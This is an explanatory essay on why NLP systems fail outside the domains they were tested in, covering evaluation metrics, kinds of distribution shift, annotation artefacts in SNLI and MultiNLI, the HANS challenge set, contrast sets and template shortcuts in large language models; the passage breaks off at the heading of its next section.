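# How natural language processing systems fail outside the domains they were tested in

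## What it means for a text system to leave its tested domain

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that builds programs to work with human language, such as programs that sort emails, extract facts from medical articles, translate, answer questions or hold a conversation. Nearly all of these programs now learn from examples. Developers test a program by counting its errors on further examples, which usually come from the same source as the ones it learned from. People then use it on the records of another hospital, the slang of another decade or the speech of another community, where it may make far more errors than the test suggested.

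### How a text system is built and scored

A company that wants to find complaints among its customers' emails might collect several thousand emails and pay people, called annotators, to mark each one as a complaint or not. The answer they record is the gold label. Developers then split the collection at random. The larger part is the training data, which a learning algorithm uses to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the gold labels. The developers score the finished model on the smaller part, the held-out test set, which plays no role in training. This is an in-domain test because both parts come from the same collection. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the field's normal practice for decades, when test data only had to differ from the training data.

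Suppose the test set holds 1,000 emails, 100 of them complaints, and the model does this:

| | Gold label: complaint | Gold label: not a complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the email | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all emails on which the model and the gold label agree, here 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. A program that never flags anything would reach 90%, so 94% is less impressive than it sounds. When the category of interest is rare, people therefore prefer two other measures. Precision is the share of flagged emails that really are complaints, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of real complaints that the model finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73. This kind of average stays near the lower of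 its two parts, so flagging every email would give an F1 of only 0.18, with 100% recall but 10% precision.

Most models in fact output a number for each email, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an email counts as flagged. With a lower threshold the model finds more complaints and usually raises more false alarms. Plotting precision against recall at every possible threshold gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it sums up how well the model ranks complaints above other mail. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random one scores about 0.10 here, the share of complaints in the test set. (Whether the number can also pass for a probability is a matter of calibration, which comes up with detectors of machine-written text.)

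Every one of these figures takes the gold labels as the truth, and every one describes this particular pile of emails.

### What a domain is

A domain is the kind of text that developers built a system for, or that people use it on. The text's source, genre, writers, period and purpose all help define it. In *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, Ramponi and Plank (2020) formally define a domain as a set of possible inputs together with p(x), the probability of meeting each input x. A task is a set of possible labels together with p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input. This definition of a domain does not specify where one domain stops and the next begins, such as whether Twitter is one domain or several. Ramponi and Plank concede that researchers do not agree on where to draw these boundaries.

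In *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, Plank (2016) trained a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, a verb or another word class, on articles from the Wall Street Journal. Its accuracy was 97.9% on held-out Journal text, 92.3% on one sample of Twitter posts and 67.2% on another. In the worse Twitter sample, 52% of the words were missing from the training data, against 28% in the better one. Knowing only that a text came from Twitter would therefore have been very little help in predicting the tagger's accuracy. Plank proposes treating a dataset as a sample from a region with blurred edges, in a space whose many dimensions include topic, genre, dialect, the writer's age and others nobody has identified. The survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) uses only three dimensions, which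 are provenance, topic and genre.

People also find the boundaries between domains hard to see. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had three people label each item in a set of texts from eleven genres. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on genre was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for passages of five sentences, while agreement on broad topic was about 0.52 for both. All three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, though it came from a work of fiction. Anyone who claims that a system "works on news" therefore needs to describe the text it was tested on.

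### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data on which developers built or tested a system and the data it meets in use. With x for the text and y for its correct label, the probability of meeting a given pair factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Each kind of shift is a change in one of these terms.

A change in p(x) alone is called covariate shift. It occurs, for example, when a model trained on reviews of last year's products is used on reviews of products that did not exist then. The vocabulary is new, but a reader would tell praise from blame exactly as before. The shift would not harm a model that had learned the right p(y|x) for every possible text, but real models have learned it, at best, for the kinds of text common in training.

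A change in p(y), with p(x|y) fixed, means that some labels become more or less common while the texts under each label look the same. This generally changes p(y|x) as well. If the complaint finder is moved to a mailbox where only 10 emails in 1,000 are complaints, it still finds 80% of them (8 emails) and still wrongly flags about 4.4% of the rest (44 emails). Precision falls from 67% to 15%, while accuracy rises to about 95%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a medical example: during an epidemic, pneumonia causes the same cough as before, but the probability of pneumonia given a cough goes up.

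The remaining kind is a change in p(y|x), where the same words call for a different label. Hupkes and colleagues give the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States, so a correct translation depends on where the reader lives. This kind of change is the hardest to notice. The textbook imagines a world in which every label flips but the inputs stay the same. No number of unlabelled inputs would reveal that change, so someone has to label new examples to detect it.

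The names for these shifts are inconsistent. Lipton and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y), while Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in p(y|x). The Moreno-Torres terminology restated in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) calls the first prior probability shift, and Dive into Deep Learning calls the second concept shift. It is safest to go by the symbols. In practice the kinds of shift also occur together. A new hospital, for example, has new abbreviations, a different mix of diseases and its own habits of diagnosis.

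### Why a high in-domain score leaves the question open

A test score is an average over the texts in the test set, so it measures how a model performs on texts like those. Two models that follow different rules can agree on nearly every test item and still give different outputs when the kind of text changes.

*Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (Elangovan, He and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the mechanism with a hypothetical case. Researchers collect 500 customer emails from organisation A and 500 from organisation B to train a model that separates satisfied customers from dissatisfied ones. Organisation A gives better service, and its emails happen to carry the signature "FROM-ORG-A". A deep learning model scores above 90% by treating the signature as a sign of satisfaction. A simpler model that looks for words such as "great" and "mediocre" scores 75%, so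 it is worse by the usual standard. But emails from organisation C have no such signature, so the first model loses its main clue there, while the second can perform roughly as before. A bigger test set from A and B would not have exposed the problem, because A's emails would still carry the signature. A rule like this, which works on the training data but is not valid for the task, is called a shortcut.

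*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for training several models on the same data so that they score similarly in-domain but behave differently elsewhere. The more such models exist, the less the data determines a single solution, a condition known as underspecification. The paper concludes that without further assumptions, in-domain validation is not a reliable way to choose the model that will do best outside the domain, though it acknowledges that other work has suggested the contrary. It adds that a good score on an outside dataset can also be an accident, which makes a single successful test outside the domain weaker evidence than it appears.

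Elangovan and colleagues sort such failures using a distinction from clinical research. A study has internal validity if the supposed cause really produced the effect measured in the study, and external validity if the result carries over to the wider population. The signature model fails on internal validity because the researchers would credit its score to skill at reading sentiment when the score came from a signature. A model that has properly learned that "good" signals approval can still fail on external validity when it encounters "heartwarming", a word it has never seen. There is no point in asking about external validity until a study has internal validity, because nobody knows what result should carry over.

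They complain that researchers blame too much on text being "out of distribution". Almost any text can count as that, because NLP has no agreed definition of the distribution, and no one has defined the population of texts that scores on popular benchmarks are meant to describe. The complaint seems right, with one qualification. If the company only ever wants to process mail from A and B, and the signatures don't change, the signature model will still be right more than 90% of the time, but the claim that it reads sentiment will be false. Whether a score is internally valid depends on the claim it is used to support, so both the claim and the population need to be stated before the test.

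Elangovan and colleagues also propose a remedy modelled on the control group. They pair each test item with a slightly altered version, such as "The movie is good" and "The movie is bad", and give the model credit only if it gets both right. In their toy example of three pairs, a model gets four of the six sentences right but only one full pair, so it scores 67% by sentence and 33% by pair. The method requires someone to guess which alterations matter.

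### Five questions to ask of a generalisation test

Tests of how systems behave beyond their training data differ so much that their results are hard to compare. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers containing 619 such experiments and sorted them along five axes. Their scheme uses the terms pretraining, for a long first stage of learning from large amounts of general text, and fine-tuning, for a shorter later stage of learning from examples of a particular task.

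| Axis | Question | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why run the test? | Practical use; comparison with human cognition; checking that the model learned the intended task; fairness |
| Generalisation type | What must the model cope with? | New combinations of known parts; new grammatical forms; new tasks; new languages; new domains; absence of accidental patterns found in training (robustness) |
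| Shift type | Which distribution changed? | p(x); p(y given x); both; several shifts at once; a shift that researchers assumed without checking |
| Shift source | Where did the difference come from? | Natural differences between collections; a natural collection split by a chosen property, such as sentence length; natural data on one side and constructed data on the other; constructed data throughout |
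| Shift locus | Between which stages does it lie? | Training and test; fine-tuning and its test; pretraining and later training; pretraining and test; several of these |

The source of the shift matters most when interpreting a result. Two natural collections, such as the notes of two hospitals, differ in the way real use differs, but they differ in many respects at once, so a drop in score does not show which difference caused it. Constructed data lets the experimenter control what changes. A challenge set, for instance, is a test built so that any system relying on a particular shortcut will fail. But its sentences may be rare in ordinary text, so the failure rate on it does not estimate the failure rate in use.

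### Why large language models do not remove the problem

Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, can still encounter text outside their domain, but their broad pretraining leaves fewer unfamiliar words and genres, so some changes in p(x) are smaller. A prompt can also help with a change in p(y|x). If it states that "it doesn't run" comes from a mascara review, the phrase is no longer ambiguous. But the user has to know that the context matters and supply it, and a model cannot learn from any amount of training text how common complaints are in one particular mailbox.

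Outsiders often cannot find out what text a model was trained on, and this is the larger difficulty. Hupkes and colleagues noted in 2022 that developers of large models frequently kept their training data private, which makes it hard to say whether a success reflects generalisation. Many studies of such models fall into the category they call "assumed shift", in which the test data is assumed to differ from the training data. Elangovan and colleagues likewise leave open whether better results come from generalisation or from memorised test material. They also cite findings that prompt changes that should make no difference moved accuracy by more than 25 points in models including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-13B. Those models are now old, and the figure may not hold for their successors.

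If a small model's training set is public, outsiders can at least compare new text with the training text. When a large model's training text is secret, they can define its domain only by the kinds of text, users and purposes for which someone has tested it. The model may well work outside that domain, but nobody has measured its performance there.

### Four points of failure

A dataset artefact is a pattern that predicts the label because of how people made the dataset, but is not part of the task. Annotation is incomplete when the gold labels omit correct answers, needed context or legitimate disagreement. Overfitting is a fit to the particulars of one source or one test set. It can arise in training, from repeatedly selecting models by the same score, or because test items were already in the training data. People misread the output when they take a score, a label or an exam result as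 evidence of something it does not measure.

The nine cases follow that order. The first, sentence inference, illustrates artefacts. The next two, document extraction and abusive language, illustrate incomplete annotation. The next three illustrate overfitting, and cover hospital notes, questions about a passage, and school mathematics and programming. The last three illustrate misread output, and cover machine-written text, medical advice, and the measurement of emotion and opinion.

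## Sentence inference: labels that could be guessed from half the question

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true or false. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the label is entailment for "There are animals outdoors," contradiction for "The dogs are sitting on a couch," and neutral for "The dogs are chasing a stick." Researchers care about NLI because they can rephrase many other tasks in terms of it. A good summary, for example, contains only what the original text entails.

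The label describes how the two sentences relate, so a program that isn't given the premise should do no better than chance. On the two standard datasets for the task, such programs did much better.

### How crowd workers wrote the hypotheses

The datasets are SNLI, released in 2015, and MultiNLI, released in 2018 and often shortened to MNLI. Their makers needed hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs. They took the premises from existing text (image captions for SNLI, a range of genres for MultiNLI) and paid people online to write the hypotheses. Each worker saw a premise and wrote three sentences about it: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Each hypothesis therefore came with the label the worker had written it to fit.

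In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suggest that workers who had to invent sentences quickly relied on a few tricks. One SNLI caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker made the scene vaguer and wrote that there were "at least three people" on the dock. For the neutral sentence, the worker added a motive, that the woman sells the sticks to support her family. For contradiction, the worker used "not". None of these sentences is wrong, but if thousands of hypotheses follow the same recipes, the label can be guessed from the recipe.

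### What the hypothesis gives away

To find out how well the labels could be predicted from the hypotheses alone, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, fastText, on only the hypotheses. It uses only which words and pairs of neighbouring words occur in a text. A model given only part of each example is called a partial-input baseline. The natural comparison is with a program that always outputs the most common label.

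| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

MultiNLI's out-of-domain test uses genres absent from the training data to check whether models can cope with new kinds of text. The hypothesis-only classifier lost less than two points on these genres (last row). Workers had written all the hypotheses under the same instructions, so their habits carried over to the new genres even though the topics did not.

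Gururangan and colleagues then looked for the telltale words using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ]

This measure is positive when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. In SNLI, entailed hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers probably used in place of "dog", "guitar" and "beach". Neutral ones contain modifiers such as "tall" and "sad", which add plausible detail. Contradictions contain "nobody" and "no", but also "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the original photographs showed dogs. None of these words is common. The five most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI each appear in at most 3.2% of contradictions, so a score of 67% has to come from many small clues.

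The length of a hypothesis is another clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Workers seem to have produced many entailments by deleting words from the premise. 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Some of these habits probably came from the instructions. The guidelines for SNLI used the two running dogs as their example. The sample answer for entailment was "There are animals outdoors", which contains two of the telltale words and drops the number of dogs. The neutral example had puppies running "to catch a stick", a purpose clause like the one about the bamboo seller's family. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers. The match is suggestive, but they did not test this explanation by giving other workers different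 instructions.

A dataset can contain such clues without the models trained on it depending on them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided each test set into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard items, which it had got wrong. They then scored three strong models of the time, which saw both sentences. These are the results on SNLI:

| Model | All items | Easy items | Hard items |
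|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

On MultiNLI the gap was wider. DIIN, the best of the three models, got 87.6% of the easy items and 64.1% of the hard ones right in the familiar genres. "Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concludes that the models relied heavily on artefacts. The gap supports this but doesn't show how heavily, because hard items may also be harder for other reasons. The models still got about 70% of the hard SNLI items right, all of which fastText by definition got wrong, so they must have used the premise or clues in the hypothesis that fastText had missed.

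Deleting the easy items is a poor fix. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed examples and becomes a clue for those labels. Many easy items also contain true information, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across labels, changing the instructions, or running a simple classifier during collection to flag overused tricks.

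The artefacts are a problem outside the dataset because they reflect habits specific to its writers. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words go with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produced under more natural conditions. A model that relies on "not" to predict contradiction has learned a habit of the paid writers that may not hold in other text.

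### Clues that span both sentences

After these results, it became natural to run a partial-input baseline on a new dataset. A high score proves that the part of the dataset the model saw contains clues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) explains why it is a mistake to be reassured by a low score, which means only that this model failed to find clues there.

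Their clearest argument is a dataset that they rigged. They put one code word in each premise (A, C or E) and one in each hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the pair of code words determines the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

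Each row and each column contains every label once, so the code word in one sentence alone gives no information about the label. A hypothesis-only or premise-only model can do no better than chance with the code words, and the dataset would pass both checks. But a model that sees both sentences can use the pair of code words to score 100% without understanding either sentence.

Real datasets contain weaker versions of this. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on SNLI. It scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, eliminating about 15% of the hypothesis-only errors.

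In one such item, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the added word is "camera". The model correctly chose the label "contradiction", probably because children in training captions that mention a camera tend to be smiling at it. Guessing that the boy is smiling is reasonable for photographs, but the word "camera" does not contradict the claim that he is crying, and a model that has learned this association may be wrong wherever people do not smile for cameras.

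SWAG, a dataset that asks for the right ending among several, already included the check in its data collection. Its wrong endings were selected to fool a group of simple classifiers, including some that saw only part of the input. BERT, given the full input, then solved the dataset easily, so the check had shown only that weak models could not exploit shortcuts in the data.

### HANS, a test built against three shortcuts

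Shared vocabulary is an obvious clue that spans both sentences. If every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment, but a model that sees only one of the sentences cannot detect the overlap. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines whether models had learned this as a rule. The paper names three versions of the rule and counts how many MultiNLI training pairs support or contradict each.

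| Shortcut | The rule | A pair that it gets wrong | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails anything made from its own words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
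| Constituent | The premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so the counts in the upper rows include those below. The overlap rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can handle those by learning a small extra rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule for everything else.

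An in-domain test set has the same imbalance, so McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set called HANS. They wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it does not, and filled in each template 1,000 times to get 30,000 pairs. They chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible, because otherwise a model could reject "the book read the student" without looking at the premise. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training data in each grammatical pattern the test required.

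HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so chance accuracy is 50%. The researchers trained four models on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN receives a grammatical tree of each sentence, and BERT is the pretrained model described above.

| Model | MultiNLI test | HANS, rule is right | HANS, overlap rule is wrong | HANS, subsequence rule is wrong | HANS, constituent rule is wrong |
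|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

A model guessing at random would score near 50% in every column. These models scored near 100% where the rules work and near zero where the rules fail, as one would expect if they were applying the rules. Among the overlap cases, BERT got 39% right when the premise joins two nouns with "and", but none right when the subject and object trade places, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer saw the doctor".

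Sentences like "The senators paid in the office danced" can confuse people too. When McCoy and colleagues tested people on HANS, crowd workers who passed some control questions got 76% right, and three linguists got 97%. Crowd workers had scored 92% on MultiNLI in earlier research, so HANS is harder. But the crowd workers McCoy tested were about as accurate on entailed pairs (75%) as on the rest (77%), whereas nearly all of the models' mistakes were on pairs that were not entailed.

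The fault could lie in the models or in the training data. Earlier work had found that the same version of BERT does well on grammatical tests that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed for the swapped sentences, but training on MultiNLI rarely required that information. SPINN did somewhat better than Decomposable Attention and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent cases after the same training, so model design also makes some difference.

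If the training data largely causes these failures, better data should reduce them. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs made from the HANS templates, equal to about 8% of the MultiNLI training set, and retrained the models. BERT and ESIM then scored 100% on HANS. Decomposable Attention, which cannot represent word order, still correctly answered only 26% of the cases where the overlap rule is wrong.

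That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the models had now practised on the exact templates in the test. The researchers therefore left some templates out of training and tested on those. BERT coped with some of them, including sentences that begin with "probably" or "certainly". But when they withheld passive sentences whose hypothesis follows, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", its accuracy on them was 0%. The training data still contained passive sentences whose hypothesis does not follow, and BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut, which was to reject all passives. On an outside set of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), the extra training raised accuracy on pairs that contradict the overlap rule from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

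### A hundred models with the same test score

HANS showed what one trained copy of BERT had learned, but not whether another copy trained the same way would have learned the same thing. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) tested this by training 100 copies. All started from the same pretrained BERT and learned from the same MultiNLI examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting values of the final layer, the small part of the model that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels.

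The 100 models performed almost identically on held-out MultiNLI examples, scoring between 83.6% and 84.8%. Pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of items on average. All 100 models labeled 6,526 of the 9,815 items correctly and 526 incorrectly.

On HANS they came apart. The figures below are for pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

| Type of sentence in the premise | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
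|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object trade places | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Contains a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Contains a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Contains two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The best model on swapped subjects and objects got 66.2% right. This is a real case of the underspecification described earlier, and chance decided which solution a developer ended up with. A team that trained a single model and saw 84% accuracy could not have known from that score whether the model could identify who visited whom.

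In the first HANS results, BERT got 0% of the swapped pairs right, but the average over the experiment's 100 runs was 19%, so that model was at the low end. The main conclusion still holds, because even the average is far below chance and every run failed on the passives. But comparisons between types of model are weak evidence when they use only one run of each, especially if the differences are small.

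### Which correlations count as artefacts

HANS works because its authors guessed in advance which shortcuts to look for. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, looked for a test that needs no such guess. They start from the claim that, in a task that really requires understanding language, no single word should predict the label by itself. Even "amazing" can appear in a scathing review, after "not" or in sarcasm. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem, and they count any word that departs from it by more than luck would explain as an artefact. The measure is a z-statistic:

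z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. SNLI's three labels are roughly equally common, so p₀ is 1/3.

A hypothetical word that occurs 90 times, 45 of them in contradictions, has a p̂ of 0.50, a denominator of about 0.050 and a z of about 3.4. Another that occurs 3,600 times, 1,440 of them in contradictions, has a p̂ of only 0.40, but its denominator is about 0.0079, so its z is about 8.5. SNLI has around 28,000 different words, and with that many tests some would look significant by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their 1% significance level by 28,000, which raises the z threshold to about 5. Only the common word exceeds that threshold, whereas PMI would rank the rare word first.

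The test flags far more words in SNLI than earlier analyses did, including very common ones. "For" and "to" are the strongest signs of a neutral hypothesis, presumably because neutral hypotheses contain many purpose clauses. To see whether models pick up such faint signals, the researchers gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They concede that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect inside a full sentence may be different.

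They also explain why a larger dataset does not help. Suppose that half of all examples containing a word have label 1 and half have label 0, but the person collecting them throws away a fraction r of those with label 0 and draws a replacement. The share of examples with label 1, among those that contain the word, is then

(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r at 0.5, that is 67%. This expression doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples in the same way only makes the bias easier to detect, both for the z-test and for a model.

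Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats all correlations alike. If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the label unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it. Eisenstein calls a label counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word would never change the label. He considers correlations between a label and the words it is invariant to dangerous, because nothing ensures that they will hold in a new domain.

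He illustrates this with a toy model of restaurant reviews. A review has probability (1 + α)/4 of praising pizza and the same probability of criticising sushi. The probabilities of criticising pizza and of praising sushi are each (1 − α)/4. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is then (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.6, a model that treats the word "pizza" as a sign of praise is right about 80% of pizza reviews. In a town with other tastes, α might be −0.6, and the same model would be right about only 20% of them.

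A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose that people who liked the food write "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often, and people who disliked it write "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" equally often. No single word now predicts the label, so the z-test finds nothing, yet changing any of these words turns praise into criticism. Such perfect balance would be very rare in real text, so most words will correlate with some label. Eisenstein argues that identifying which of those correlations are a threat requires knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) goes further, arguing that most correlated features in NLP tasks do affect the label.

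Eisenstein seems right about what makes a correlation harmful, and the z-test is still useful for listing words that might cause problems. But it tests only one word at a time, a limitation neither side dwells on. It would miss the code words of Feng and colleagues, since each appears equally often with every label. Negation in NLI is awkward for both accounts. Adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes the correct label, so a model should not learn to ignore it. The mistake is to treat "not" as a contradiction without checking the premise.

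### Small edits that change the answer

Experts can put their knowledge of a task into its test by editing the test items. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a dataset's creators make slight changes to items from their own test set, usually so that the correct answer changes too. The edited versions of one original item form a contrast set. For instance, one dataset asks which of two events came first. In "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", her selection came first. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order.

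Nearly all the words stay the same, so any accidental clue in the original remains but now points to the wrong answer. A model that relied on the clue should fail on the edited version. The main score is consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right. The paired test items described earlier are scored the same way.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets by editing test items from ten datasets, and they estimate that one person can produce about 1,000 items in about a week. The best models of the time did worse on the edited items, by up to 25% on some datasets, even though the team had not consulted any model while editing. They avoided this because a test built from one model's mistakes may be unfairly hard for that model and too easy for others.

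Compared with HANS, a contrast set uses more natural sentences and does not require its makers to name a shortcut. But it is less informative about causes, because an error on an edited sentence does not show which clue misled the model. A contrast set can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because nobody can write down every sentence close to a given one.

Careless edits also make poor training data. *Competency Problems* applied the z-test to edited film reviews and found as many suspicious words as in the originals. Every edit had reversed the review's label, so a word once associated with praise could become just as strongly associated with criticism. Most of the suspicious words disappeared in a set of yes-or-no questions, where a little under half of the edits involving a typical word changed the answer.

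### Sentence patterns in large language models

All of these results concern models that are small by current standards, most of which learned the task from a single dataset. Today's large language models learn from far more text, so the habits of a few thousand caption writers should matter less. But these models are also fine-tuned on collections of instructions, which people often build by putting many examples into a few fixed wordings, and a model can learn those patterns too.

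Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (*Learning the Wrong Lessons*, 2025) tested whether models tie a question's subject matter to its grammatical pattern, meaning its sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun, verb. They took pairs of linked facts derived from Wikipedia, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre, and gave each type of link its own pattern. For example, they wrote that every place was "generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, but used a differently structured sentence with much the same meaning for works and their genres. They then fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 21,606 such sentences.

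They then tested the models on five variants of each prompt. The example questions below are the paper's illustrations, not the test sentences, and the accuracies are for the largest model. "Own pattern" means the prompt used the pattern that went with that type of fact in training. "Borrowed pattern" means it used a pattern from another subject, such as the genre sentence for a question about a country.

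| Variant | Illustration | Own pattern | Borrowed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording from training | "Where is Paris located?" | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms, same pattern | "Where is Paris undefined?" | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same pattern | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase, new pattern | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | 84% | 50% |

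The antonym row is the most telling. Accuracy there fell 37 points when the pattern was borrowed from another subject, which should not have happened if the high score came only from memorising that Paris goes with France. Shaib and colleagues therefore blame the pattern only when accuracy is high on wording that has lost its sense and drops sharply when the pattern comes from another subject. Model size did not help much. With exact wording, the smallest model fell from 93% to 42% and the middle one from 92% to 51%. The larger models did handle paraphrases better, as long as the paraphrase stayed within the subject.

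The random-word row shows that the fine-tuned models usually failed on prompts like "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The paper's most striking example, in which a model answers "France" to that prompt, is therefore not typical.

The design also makes the effect easy to produce. The researchers kept the sentences vague so that no word would hint at the subject. The pattern was therefore often the best evidence of which fact was being requested, and it was perfectly reliable in training. A person who had learned from those sentences might also hesitate when asked what a city "shares an established relationship" with. The experiment shows that a large model will learn such a link when the data contains one, but not how often ordinary training data contains one.

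Shaib and colleagues also tested released models using FlanV2, a real collection of instructions built from fixed templates. The tasks included E-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, and judging the sentiment of tweets. The researchers could not know which templates each model associated with which task, so they inferred it. They counted a template as in-domain for an item if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. Then they reworded the templates with synonyms and tested again.

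| Model | Tweets, in-domain | Tweets, cross-domain | E-SNLI, in-domain | E-SNLI, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |

Three of the four models did much worse with cross-domain templates, but the sorting method alone would produce some drop. If a model has already failed with a template, it will probably fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whether the cause is the template's grammar or just confusing wording. GPT-4o's other scores also do not fully match expectations. On E-SNLI it got 89% with antonyms in the in-domain templates, twice its score with synonyms. It may have inferred the task from the sentence pair and made little use of the instruction.

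The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could confirm training on FlanV2 only for OLMo-2. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so their results don't show whether those steps would reduce the effect of a familiar pattern.

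## Extracting facts from documents: correct answers missing from the labels

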